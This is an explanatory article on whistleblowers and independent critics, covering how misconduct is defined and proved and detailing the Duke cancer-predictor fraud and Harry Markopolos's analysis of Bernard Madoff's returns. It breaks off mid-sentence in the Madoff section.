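# Whistleblowers and independent critics who exposed fraud and unsafe claims in research, medicine, finance and AI

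## Who the critics are and how an exposure proceeds

Whistleblowers and independent critics expose fraud, error or danger that they have no power to stop themselves. Nearly all research laboratories, hospitals, investment firms and software companies answer to somebody whose job is to check them. Even so, junior staff and outsiders have found problems that the checkers missed, including unsound cancer predictors at Duke University, unreliable blood tests at Theranos, and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. These cases raise the question of how far oversight depends on people whom nobody appointed to do it.

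A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who reports its wrongdoing or dangers to someone able to act. Most researchers start from the definition in Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), where the whistleblower discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices and lacks the authority to end them. The definition excludes an employee who dislikes a legitimate policy and proposes a better one. Scholars disagree about whether complaints to one's own managers count as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli include them, partly because any report shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* instead uses the term "internal reporting" for these complaints and "external whistleblowing" for reports to the press or a government agency.

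An independent critic checks an organisation's claims from outside, without being appointed by it. A formal overseer is a body whose job is to check, such as a regulator, auditor, ethics board or journal. An invited reviewer is an outside evaluator that a company chooses to give access to, and that choice affects how much the review is worth. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the public cannot weigh an outside test of an AI model without knowing how much access the tester had, whether the developer paid, and what the tester may not disclose. They cite the research group Epoch's assessment of OpenAI's o3 model before its release as a sign that norms for disclosing these details need strengthening.

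These roles often overlap. Sholto David, a biologist living in Wales, criticised papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston in a blog post of January 2024 and sued the institute that April, as Cancer Health reported. He was an independent critic, but he sued under the *qui tam* provisions of the False Claims Act, which let a private person sue on the US government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. The Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* lists his whistleblower share as $2,625,000. Securities law is similarly broad. The rule in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, accepts "independent analysis" as well as "independent knowledge". In guidance that Zuckerman Law quotes, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adds that a study of public documents can qualify if it reveals something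 not generally known.

Some insiders also fit more than one category. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts and then alleged that the department had transferred him against his will. Oversight was his job, but the transfer, if it happened as he alleged, is the kind of treatment whistleblowers face. Christopher Wylie, who described how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, was a former insider at the firm but an outsider to Facebook.

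### Four charges and the proof each one needs

US rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. In the federal wording that Northern Kentucky University reproduces, fabrication means making up results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is using another person's ideas or words without credit. For federally funded health research, the rule in the eCFR requires a finding of misconduct to show that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the charge is more likely true than not. The National Law Review reports that the 2024 definition of recklessness is indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

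A critic who shows that one image appears twice in a paper under different labels has therefore proved that the paper is wrong, but not who copied the image or why. Answering those questions requires the laboratory's raw files. Under the rule, if accused researchers deliberately destroy the records after learning of the allegation, or claim to have them and refuse to hand them over, that is also evidence of misconduct.

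Error is easier to prove than misconduct, because a critic who repeats a calculation from the published data and gets a different answer doesn't have to show motive. The US Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. When a researcher accused of misconduct claims honest error, its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) advises universities to compare the claim with the raw records, look for a pattern across other papers and grant applications, ask whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, and see whether most of the errors moved the data towards the hypothesis. If each error were equally likely to go either way, ten errors would all favour the hypothesis about once in a thousand cases. This last test is weaker than it looks, though, because a researcher who rechecks only disappointing results will catch the unfavourable errors and publish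 the others without intending to deceive.

Dana-Farber's December 2025 settlement falls between the two charges. The institute admitted that 14 publications contained misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that a supervising researcher had not provided sufficient oversight. It cooperated with the government and took remedial measures. The Department of Justice still describes the claims as allegations only, with no determination of liability.

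To expose an unsafe product, a critic has to show how it performs but does not have to prove intent. Suppose a maker claims one failure in a hundred uses and an outside tester records five in a hundred. If the claim were true, only about one such test in 290 would produce five or more failures by chance. The maker's best reply is usually that the tester chose unusual cases, so the choice of cases matters as much as the number of failures.

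The hardest charge to prove concerns a risk that people judge differently. An engineer and a manager may agree that a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster and disagree about whether to sell it. Laboratory records can't settle that disagreement, and the misconduct rule excludes "differences of opinion" for the same reason. A critic can prove a narrower charge, for instance that a company broke its own safety policy or hid its own estimate. Even then the law may not help. As Bommasani and colleagues note, releasing an AI model in breach of the developer's safety policy may be clearly risky without being illegal anywhere, and many existing whistleblower protections cover only violations of law.

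### From noticing to an authority's answer

Near and Miceli break whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the reporter. The process is longer from the critic's side. Someone notices a fault, checks it, reports it inside the organisation, gets a response and goes outside, and then an authority acts or does not. The attempt can fail at any of these steps.

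People need access to notice wrongdoing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied worked for the organisation they exposed. Outsiders may not know that anything is wrong. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the discovery in 2016 that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by "ethnic affinity". Excluded users had no way to see that an advertisement was missing. Facebook at first defended the categories as positive tools, but three months later removed them for housing, credit and employment advertisements.

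Checking a suspicion takes skill and records, and a suspicion that nobody can confirm tends to stay private. In a survey of nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations, Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, found that people who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the wrong was serious.

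A whistleblower next needs someone to tell and some belief that telling them will do any good. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% ranked effectiveness among their two most important motives for reporting, while about 40% ranked protection from retaliation among them. Anonymity helps less than one might expect, because the content of a report often identifies the person who made it. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) examined the case files of Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, and found that in most cases very few people knew the facts, sometimes only one.

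The organisation may then act on the report or ignore it, sometimes rightly, because some charges are frivolous. In US health research, a federal rule requires the university to notify the accused, secure the records and normally finish a first inquiry within 90 days. The university moves to a full investigation only if the allegation may have substance. It is also the accused person's employer, so it has an interest in the outcome of the process it oversees. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) argues that in Britain's National Health Service, co-workers mostly determine what happens to a report by backing it, ignoring it or working against it. The paper cites an independent review of University Hospitals Birmingham, which described both managers and colleagues labelling people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak. If the theory is right, laws that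 address only the manager and the reporter leave out the people who most affect the outcome.

Critics most need legal protection or a lawyer when they report outside their organisation. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports and at least 83% of the last ones went to an external party. Independent critics have no internal channel, so they start by writing to a journal or a university. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) offers unusually good evidence that the choice of audience matters. Brookes ran an anonymous website that displayed suspect images from biology papers, checking each tip with forensic software before posting it. Legal threats closed the site in January 2013. By then 274 papers had appeared on it, while another 223 with similar faults never did. Informants had reported both sets to journals, universities and funders.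 By December 2013, 23% of the papers on the website had received a correction or retraction, against 3.1% of the others.

The comparison is fairer than most because lawyers, not the merits of the complaints, determined which papers went unpublicised. Its weaknesses are that the unpublicised papers were somewhat older, a small number of anonymous people supplied all the tips, and Brookes could not confirm that every complaint had arrived. No action had been taken on more than three quarters of the publicised papers.

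An exposure reaches the authority last. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) can be used to count how cases end at the agency, and Martin and Merrill (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, give the figures for the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Cases closed | 119 | 177 |
| – closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
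| – investigated, no misconduct found | 31 | 43 |
| – investigated, federal office declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |
| – federal finding of misconduct | 6 | 2 |

The US Office of Research Integrity made only two misconduct findings in 2025, but universities upheld many more complaints. The office declines to pursue a case when the university has already found misconduct and a separate federal finding seems unwarranted, or when the university's own penalties seem sufficient. So in at least 82 of the 127 cases that closed after an investigation that year, the university had upheld the critic's charge. Dividing findings by allegations doesn't give a reliable success rate either, because many cases closed in one year began in another. The number of findings also depends on the office's own circumstances. When it published only three in 2021, a spokesperson blamed pandemic closures and staffing,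 among other things, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*.

Two further provisions of the misconduct rule can leave a critic with no answer. One generally limits cases to the six years before the allegation, with exceptions for work that the accused has since reused and for dangers to public health. The other allows only people who need to know to learn the names of those involved while a case is open. In finance, the obstacle is the number of tips. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, though awards follow penalties and so mostly reward tips from earlier years.

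### What published figures, inside knowledge and outside tests can show

Published numbers and images are the most open kind of evidence. Anyone with the skill can repeat a critic's check, so the critic's own honesty hardly matters. These checks can establish that numbers or images are impossible, inconsistent or duplicated, but they seldom show who was responsible, and they cannot detect a fraud whose published numbers are all plausible.

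Insiders can report what people knew, what they said to each other and which results they left out, and this can prove intent. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust until documents or a second witness support it. An insider may also see only one part of the business or bear a grudge, as at least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers appeared to.

A critic can test a product without an informant or published data. The test shows how that version of the product handled the cases tried that day, but not what the maker knew. For AI systems, the obstacle is permission. Many models are open to the public, but Bommasani and colleagues describe terms of service that often prohibit safety research, which exposes testers to a ban or legal action.

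### Why famous cases mislead

Almost everything people know about exposures comes from the ones that worked, and this selection effect can be large. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people accuse their employers of wrongdoing and 300 of them are correct. Of those 300, 30 are publicly vindicated and the other 270 give up or get nowhere. Of the 700 who are mistaken, 5 become known for a false charge. A reader who collects all 35 known cases will find the critic right in 30 and may conclude that critics are right 86% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

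The same collection also misleads about what makes a critic succeed. Suppose that 240 of the 300 correct accusers persisted for more than a year and 24 of them won, while 6 of the 60 who stopped sooner also won. Persistence made no difference, since one in ten won either way. But 80% of the vindicated critics were persistent, so a biographer who studied only them would credit persistence for their success.

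Beri and Baker drew their sample at random from lists of notable whistleblowers by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They acknowledge that it contains no cases in which reporting ultimately failed or everybody kept quiet. Only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, which they attribute largely to fame, since a named hero makes a better news story. Fame may also inflate the share of insiders, which is at least 90% in their sample but 62% in the SEC figure they cite. They partly corrected for the missing failures by comparing each person's first report with the last, which captures some failed attempts.

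Collections of known exposures leave out suspects who were cleared as well as critics who failed. Brookes notes that journals and universities often investigate in private and publish nothing when they find no fault, so outsiders cannot tell an unfounded complaint from an ignored one. For this reason, no collection of exposures, however large, can show the base rate, the share of all papers, firms or products that are faulty. Estimating that share requires a sample chosen without knowing which items were faulty.

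## The Duke cancer predictors: a student, two statisticians and a newsletter

In October 2006 Anil Potti, a junior oncologist at Duke University in North Carolina, and his mentor, the genomics professor Joseph Nevins, together with colleagues, published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drug would help a particular patient. Oncologists usually know how often a drug works but not for whom. About 70% of ovarian cancer patients respond to the standard first treatment, and a test that identified the other 30% in advance would spare them a toxic drug that wouldn't help them.

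The method relied on cell lines, which are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests drugs on a standard panel of about 60 of them and publishes how strongly each drug slows the growth of each line. For a given drug, Potti and Nevins took the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines. They used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to find the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A computer model then used the activity of those genes in a patient's tumour to classify the patient as sensitive or resistant to the drug. Because the panel's results are public, the same method could in principle produce a predictor for every chemotherapy drug in use.

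Other scientists took up the idea quickly. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, counted 212 papers that had cited the method by August 2009. A European study co-authored by Potti and Nevins suggested that the predictors could raise the response rate in one group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%. In 2007 and 2008 Duke opened three clinical trials, two in lung cancer and one in breast cancer, that used the predictors to help choose patients' drugs.

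### Rebuilding the analysis from the published files

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, examined the method because colleagues there wanted to use it. The papers did not describe the calculations fully enough to repeat, so they worked backwards from the raw data and reported results to infer what the Duke group had done, an approach they called forensic bioinformatics.

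Baggerly and Coombes began by comparing patient counts. Potti and Nevins had tested their predictor for the drug doxorubicin on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive and 99 resistant. The public data they cited came from an earlier study of 122 patients, of whom 94 were sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 resistant. The nearly reversed proportions suggested that somebody had swapped the labels. Baggerly and Coombes raised this and other problems in a letter that *Nature Medicine* published in November 2007. In a reply published alongside it, Potti and Nevins said the labels were accurate. They admitted errors in the posted data, figures and gene lists but said nearly all were clerical and did not affect the predictors. They also cited two newer papers as proof that the method worked.

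The Duke team had also posted a data file with 144 unnamed columns, 22 for the cell lines used to build the predictor and 122 for the patient samples used to test it. To identify the cell lines, Baggerly and Coombes processed the NCI's public data in the same way and compared it with the file until all 8,958 rows matched perfectly. The sensitive and resistant labels were reversed. The group labelled sensitive included a line called NCI/ADR-RES, where "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

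Only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct, because 24 samples appeared two to four times each. Some were labeled both sensitive and resistant, including one that appeared once as sensitive and three times as resistant. A model gives identical samples the same prediction, so it would always be right for some copies of these samples and wrong for others. After a second published correction in August 2008, the Duke group replaced the file with a list of 95 samples. Only 80 of these were distinct, and six of them still had both labels. On the new list, 61 patients were labeled resistant, but 29 of them were sensitive by the rules of the study that had supplied the samples.

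The Duke paper's gene list for the lung cancer drug cisplatin was wrong. The activity of the 45 genes it named did not separate the sensitive cell lines from the resistant ones. When Baggerly and Coombes moved down one row in the data table for each gene, the two groups separated clearly, and the Duke software then reproduced the published figure exactly. The one-row shift accounted for 41 of the 45 genes. The paper had singled out the other four as biologically convincing, because they help cells repair DNA and so might let a tumour survive cisplatin. The software selected none of these four, and the chips in the study could not measure two of them.

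The labels were reversed in the predictor for pemetrexed, which one of the trials was using, and in at least one published version of every predictor that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one place. Reversing the labels does more harm when the predictor is more accurate. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would respond to a drug and doctors can treat only 30. If they choose at random, about 21 of the 30 will respond. A perfect predictor would pick 30 patients who all respond, but with its labels reversed it would pick the 30 who do not.

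When Baggerly and Coombes followed the Duke method without the errors, their predictions were no better than chance. Reversing such predictions does not make them worse, so patients in the trials may have received a nearly random choice between drugs rather than systematically the wrong one. Duke's ethics board had judged the risk low because the predictors chose only among standard treatments. But patients joined the trials on the understanding that the test might help them, and the statisticians warned that it might put them at risk.

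Baggerly and Coombes did not accuse anyone of misconduct. They described simple mistakes that poor documentation had hidden.

### What a medical student found in the laboratory

Bradford Perez, a third-year medical student at Duke, joined Potti's laboratory in August 2007 on a fellowship from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity. He wrote a paper that applied the laboratory's predictors to lung tumours and noticed that Potti did not want to include the details of the analysis. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* sent back comments from four reviewers, who objected that nobody could reproduce the findings. *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab* (Goldberg, 2015), an investigation based on internal emails, reports that the exchange in *Nature Medicine* had alerted the reviewers. Paul Goldberg edits The Cancer Letter, the subscription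 newsletter that published the investigation.

The outsiders' letter had not persuaded Potti and Nevins, but it helped prompt Perez, an insider, to check the laboratory's work. He could open files whose contents Baggerly and Coombes could only infer, and he soon found a flaw in how the laboratory measured its success.

A model fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. Cross-validation corrects for this by holding back some samples, building the model on the rest and testing it on those held back, then repeating the process with different samples. The correction works only if the held-back samples play no part in building the model. For some of its predictors, Potti's laboratory used all the samples to compare every gene between the sensitive and resistant groups, and kept the genes that differed most, before starting cross-validation. Perez warned in *The Med Student's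 Memo* that this could give an accuracy above 90% on random samples.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher has 20 cell lines and labels ten of them sensitive and ten resistant at random. The researcher then invents 10,000 genes by tossing a coin for each gene in each cell line, with heads for "on" and tails for "off". A gene matches a label if it is on in a sensitive line or off in a resistant one. None of these genes carries any information, but because there are so many, about 59 will match the labels in at least 16 of the 20 cell lines by luck.

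The researcher predicts each cell line's label by a majority vote of those 59 genes. Each gene is right about 81% of the time, and their errors fall on different lines, so the majority is almost never wrong. Holding back one line and predicting its label doesn't show that the predictor works, because that line already helped to choose the genes. If the researcher had chosen the genes using only the other 19 lines, the vote on the twentieth would have been right half the time, as it would be for any new patient.

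Perez also found that the laboratory removed samples that did not fit. For one radiation predictor, it dropped more than half of the original 59 cell lines because they worsened the cross-validation results. Different versions of the laboratory's software gave drastically different results, yet the group had published papers using more than one version and called the predictions accurate each time.

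Potti responded that the bias from how the genes were chosen did not matter as long as independent data later confirmed the predictor. That is correct, since a predictor built from noise would fail on new patients, but Perez objected that some of the predictors had never been tested this way. Potti replied that the method as a whole had passed, which assumes that if it worked once, it would work for every drug. Baggerly and Coombes had already questioned whether it had worked at all.

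### The deans send the complaint to Nevins

In March 2008 Perez took these concerns to the medical school's deans. One associate dean advised Perez to go to Nevins, saying Nevins would want to know about any misconduct in his laboratories, but declined to come to the meeting because Nevins was a personal friend. Perez then wrote a three-page memo asking Duke to stop all further analysis and have independent people test every predictor without knowing the right answers. Perez added that they should get the data from its original sources, without going through the researchers.

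The account of the 31 March meeting comes from Perez's email that evening and a later deposition. By this account, Nevins said the matter fell somewhere between a difference of opinion and research fraud, acknowledged a serious conflict of interest, and asked for the chance to deal with it personally. Nevins also asked Perez not to send the memo to the Howard Hughes institute, because doing so would in effect start an internal investigation. Perez agreed and told the associate dean that a formal investigation did not seem necessary yet.

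Nevins and Potti answered the memo in writing in April. They thanked Perez for spotting the duplicated samples, blamed the hospital that had supplied them, and denied ever misrepresenting data. They called many of the disputed points "judgment calls" and promised to recheck every dataset they had posted. They reported that the doxorubicin predictor had been right 81% of the time with the duplicates and was right 76% of the time without them, so their conclusion stood. But 99 of the 122 original samples were labeled "resistant", so calling every sample resistant would also have been right 81% of the time.

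A university dean then wrote to the Howard Hughes institute that there had been "no allegations of scientific misconduct" and that the parties had separated amicably. Perez's accompanying letter left out the detailed criticism. By then, Perez had given up authorship of at least four manuscripts and an award from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, and had repeated the third year of medical school in another laboratory.

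The Cancer Letter argues that an honest recheck in 2008 would have revealed the fraud two years earlier. That is plausible, because a comparison with the original records revealed it in 2010. In 2015 Duke told the newsletter that it had supported Perez in 2008 and since, and that it would have handled many things differently with more complete information, but it did not answer specific questions. Perez, by then a doctor in training at Duke, said that staying had been the best choice personally and professionally.

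### Journals, an external review and a restart

The statisticians outside Duke were making little headway with the medical journals. The Institute of Medicine's *Gene Expression–Based Tests Developed at Duke University and Used in Clinical Trials*, part of a committee report on the affair, records that the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* rejected their letter about the cisplatin predictor. *Nature Medicine* rejected their second letter in 2008, and *The Lancet Oncology* rejected one about the European study. In June 2009 they learned that Duke was using the predictors in trials. That September a statistics journal, the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, published their full reanalysis online.

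Journals generally leave investigations to the author's university, but the Duke committee that checked the scientific merit of the trials had apparently relied on the journals' decisions to publish.

The committee also found that the genomics institute where Potti and Nevins worked ran the trials outside the normal controls of Duke's cancer centre, and that some investigators had not disclosed patents on the predictors or financial ties to companies set up to sell them. Potti had told the NCI in a March 2008 grant application that it was probably premature to use the pemetrexed predictor to sort patients, yet a Duke trial was using it to choose patients' treatment.

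The NCI had independently come to doubt the predictors. In 2009 its reviewers rejected a proposal for a further trial because it contradicted the published studies. They also noticed from the proposal that Duke was already treating patients based on similar predictors, and the NCI contacted the university. Duke suspended the three trials in October 2009, and its ethics board commissioned two outside statisticians to review the method, keeping their names secret to protect them from reprisal.

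While the reviewers worked, the Duke group posted new data on the cisplatin and pemetrexed predictors. Baggerly found that all the samples used to validate them had the wrong labels, and he sent a report to Duke on 9 November. University officials showed it to Nevins, who asked them not to pass it on to the reviewers. The officials agreed, and later said they had feared it might bias the review. Nevins had also influenced an earlier inquiry into his own group's work, when he took charge of the student's complaint eighteen months before.

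The reviewers reported in December that the predictors were "viable and likely to succeed", but also that they could not find a description of the statistical methods detailed enough to reproduce the papers. They agreed with Nevins and Potti that the pemetrexed predictor put no patients in danger because no trial was using it, although one was. The committee took this error as a sign that the two had been in direct contact with the reviewers and had been able to mislead them.

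Even a more careful review might have reached the same verdict, because the reviewers worked from data that the Duke investigators supplied. If somebody has altered data to fit a result, repeating the calculation gives the same result. In one validation set of 133 breast cancer patients, the Duke version had the correct totals of 34 who responded to treatment and 99 who did not, but 24 patients had the wrong label. Because 12 responders were labelled as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders, counting patients, which had exposed the problem in the leukaemia data, would not have revealed the errors.

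Duke restarted the trials in January 2010. Two deans announced that the reviewers' independent analysis had confirmed the method, and the university kept the report confidential. But Duke had sent a copy to the NCI, and The Cancer Letter obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act and published it that spring. The report showed that the reviewers had been unable to find the methods they needed to reproduce the work.

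### A scholarship that Potti never won

On 16 July 2010 the newsletter published *Prominent Duke Scientist Claimed Prizes He Didn't Win, Including Rhodes Scholarship* (Goldberg, 2010), which reported that Potti had claimed a Rhodes scholarship in applications for federal grants and in one that won $729,000 from the American Cancer Society. The Rhodes Trust had no record of it. Some versions of his CV placed the scholarship in Australia, although Rhodes scholars study only at Oxford. The Australian institute where he claimed a research fellowship had never heard of him. Potti replied by email that he had been "a nominee" and that he could explain several of the other discrepancies.

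Within a week, Duke put Potti on leave. On 19 July, 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the director of the NCI asking for action on the trials. Two of the European study's co-authors, writing on behalf of 15 of its scientists, told *The Lancet Oncology* that they had "grave concerns" about the study's validity, the Associated Press (2010) reported. Duke suspended the trials again on 23 July, and the Duke Chronicle reported that the American Cancer Society had stopped payments on the grant.

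In the following months William Barry, a Duke statistician, found the original laboratory measurements for one of the cisplatin experiments and saw that they differed from the values the NCI had received. The predictor agreed with the altered values but had no relation to the real ones. Perez had suggested in March 2008 that Barry be asked to sit in on a meeting with Potti. Duke told the NCI in October 2010 that several datasets were corrupt. It closed two of the trials in November and the third in February 2011. Potti resigned in November 2010 and accepted full responsibility for a series of anomalies in the handling of the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Duke's Anil Potti resigns*.

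### Retractions, patients and findings

Duke identified 40 papers with original data on which Potti was an author, and by August 2011 it expected to retract two-thirds of them wholly or in part. The Cancer Letter counted 117 patients in the three trials, while the Institute of Medicine's figures, which a Duke official supplied in July 2010, add up to 127. According to The BMJ, patients sued in 2011, alleging that the trials were fraudulent and had exposed them to unnecessary and harmful chemotherapy. The findings about the data do not show whether a particular patient would have done better on another drug.

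In its 2012 report, the Institute of Medicine committee suggested that problems like Duke's were probably not unique to Duke, and recommended that researchers finalize every detail of a predictor and validate it before using it on patients. Duke had wrongly told the committee that nobody had used the university's reporting channels, and the committee wondered whether staff lacked confidence in them. The Cancer Letter later published an email from October 2010, before the committee first met, in which Duke's vice dean for research discussed with the chancellor how to handle the Perez documents.

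Duke also told the committee that it had surveyed all 162 of Potti's co-authors and that none had raised a concern before the university contacted them. The statement was accurate, but the survey covered only people who had remained co-authors, so it left out Perez, who had taken his name off the papers in protest.

The federal Office of Research Integrity published its findings in November 2015, nine years after Baggerly's first questions to Duke. *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) states that Potti reversed the outcomes of 24 of the 133 breast cancer patients, switched the recurrence status of 46 of the 89 samples used for a lung cancer predictor, and changed values in the cisplatin data sent to the NCI. It also describes a grant application in which Potti claimed that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. The notice lists nine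 published papers containing false data, all since retracted. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted supervision of any federally funded health research for five years. The notice makes no finding against Nevins, who had told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2012 that somebody must have manipulated the data deliberately.

### Why the CV moved Duke when the statistics had not

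Statistical criticism led Duke to suspend the trials once, in October 2009, but the university then persuaded itself that a review had answered the criticism. The CV story led to a suspension that lasted, and several differences between that story and the statistical criticism help explain why.

The claim to a Rhodes scholarship was much easier to check than the science. Baggerly and Coombes spent about 1,500 hours on their reanalysis, and a dean who wanted to judge it needed either their skills or someone else's opinion, whereas the Rhodes Trust could check the scholarship against a list of names. The false claim was also harder to call a difference of opinion, as Perez's superiors had called his concerns in 2008. Duke's leaders told the Institute of Medicine committee that they had at first taken the statisticians' criticism for a dispute about arcane methods. That explains why they did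 not act before September 2009, when the published paper warned of danger to patients, but not why they later withheld Baggerly's report.

The reviewers had taken nearly all of the researcher's data on trust. The invented scholarship proved nothing about the cell lines, but it was a reason to stop extending that trust. Harold Varmus, the NCI's director, later told The Cancer Letter that the CV had mattered only because it made people pay more attention to the underlying problem.

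It was also clearer that Duke, rather than a journal or a funder, should deal with the CV, because an employer can discipline staff for lying about their qualifications. Two weeks after the story, Goldberg (2010) reported that the *New England Journal of Medicine* would say only that it would consider the 2006 paper Potti had published there if Duke's inquiry found something relevant. David Beer, a cancer researcher at the University of Michigan, told the newsletter that he had raised problems with that paper years before and that both the editor and Nevins had refused to withdraw it. The journal retracted it in March 2011.

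The Cancer Letter has claimed that the trials stopped for good only because of its report on the CV, but they might have stopped anyway, because the NCI was already checking the data. In April 2010 the NCI discovered that one of its grants was partly paying for a Duke trial, and it used the grant to demand the data and code for the cisplatin predictor. Its staff could not reproduce the results. On 29 June, more than two weeks before the CV report, the NCI told Nevins and Potti to produce the original data, and Barry got the job of verifying it, which exposed the alterations. The report probably still kept some patients from enrolling in the meantime, because the trials were open when Barry began and his work took until October.

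## Critics who worked from published figures: Madoff, Gino and Toner-Rodgers

Baggerly and Coombes could check the Duke predictors against public records of the samples. Critics often have much less, perhaps only a column of monthly returns or a table of results. They can still check whether the reported numbers could have arisen as their author says. In 2000 a Boston options specialist did this with the returns of Bernard Madoff's fund. Critics have since done the same with the psychology experiments of Francesca Gino at Harvard and with an economics paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT.

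### Madoff's returns and the options market

Harry Markopolos managed options portfolios at Rampart Investment Management, which wanted to compete with Madoff for clients. His colleague Frank Casey told him about the remarkably steady returns of Madoff's fund and obtained a one-page marketing document that described the strategy and listed monthly results from January 1993 to March 2000. Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes of studying the document and proved it mathematically in less than four hours.

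Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion", in which he bought 30 to 35 large American shares chosen to move with the S&P 100, an index of 100 big companies. He said he then sold call options on the index, which entitle their buyer to any gain above a set level, and bought put options, which pay their owner for any fall below a lower level. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, sells calls at 102 and buys puts at 98, and the option prices cancel out. If the market rises 10%, the fund gains $2, and if it falls 10%, the fund loses $2. If the market moves by less than 2%, the fund moves with it. The options limit the fund's gains and losses, but it should still lose money in most months when the market falls.

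In a March 2001 submission, now among the SEC (2001) exhibits on Madoff, Markopolos compared Madoff's fund with the S&P 500 over 87 months. The index fell in 26 of those months, while the fund reported a loss in only three. In August 1998, the index lost 14.58% and the fund reported a gain of 0.30%. The correlation between their returns over the whole period was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they move in step. Markopolos told Congress that he would not have questioned a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6.

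Some investors attributed this to Madoff's skill. One told Markopolos that Madoff had moved entirely into cash ahead of market declines in 1998 and 1999. But the skill would have had to be extraordinary. Even if it gave Madoff an even chance of avoiding a loss in each month when the market fell, the chance of three or fewer losses in 26 such months would be only about one in 23,000.

Skill could not explain the fund's claimed options trades. According to the marketing document, the fund sold calls and bought puts worth as much as its shares. Exchanges publish the number of option contracts outstanding, known as open interest. On 2 May 2000 the Chicago Board Options Exchange had 102,745 calls and 122,731 puts outstanding on the S&P 100. Each contract covers 100 times the index, which closed that day at 776.75, so the calls covered about $8 billion of shares (102,745 × 100 × $776.75) and the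 puts about $9.5 billion.

Markopolos estimated that Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion or more. The fund would have needed 38% of all the call options in existence at $3 billion, and 88% at $7 billion. Journalists investigating the fund believed it held over $12 billion, which would have required one and a half times as many calls as existed. By 2008 Markopolos put the fund at $30 billion in his emails to the SEC.

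Madoff might have held no options on 2 May, because he reportedly invested for only a few days or weeks at a time, six to eight times a year, according to Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm. But then open interest would have had to jump by billions of dollars several times a year, and other traders would have noticed.

Madoff could also have arranged options privately with banks, and these would not appear in the exchange's count. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), given to the Senate by the SEC's Inspector General, describes internal emails in which employees of another investment firm had considered this possibility. SEC examiners found the emails in April 2004. The seller of the puts would have had to cover losses on billions of dollars of shares, and in one email an employee called it inconceivable that Madoff could find a partner for such trades.

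These calculations showed that the returns did not come from the advertised strategy, but they did not identify the real source. Markopolos at first gave the SEC more than one possible explanation. Madoff also ran a large brokerage, so he could have been front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price movements they cause. Markopolos calculated that this could produce real returns of 30% to 60%. Alternatively, Madoff could have been running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money.

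A trip to Europe in 2002 led Markopolos to conclude that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme rather than front-running. He met 14 private banks and investment funds, and all of them boasted that Madoff would take more money from them even though he was officially closed to new investors. A Ponzi scheme collapses without new money, but a front-runner would turn it away because it lowers returns and raises the risk of discovery.

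### What the SEC received and did not check

The SEC received versions of Markopolos's analysis in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". By then Markopolos had nearly 15 years of monthly results from Fairfield Sentry, the largest fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff. Only seven months showed losses, all very small.

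Markopolos was not alone. Kotz counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008, as well as two sceptical articles in 2001. The agency conducted three examinations and two investigations, and in none of them did its staff verify Madoff's trades with an independent third party. Several times they came close:

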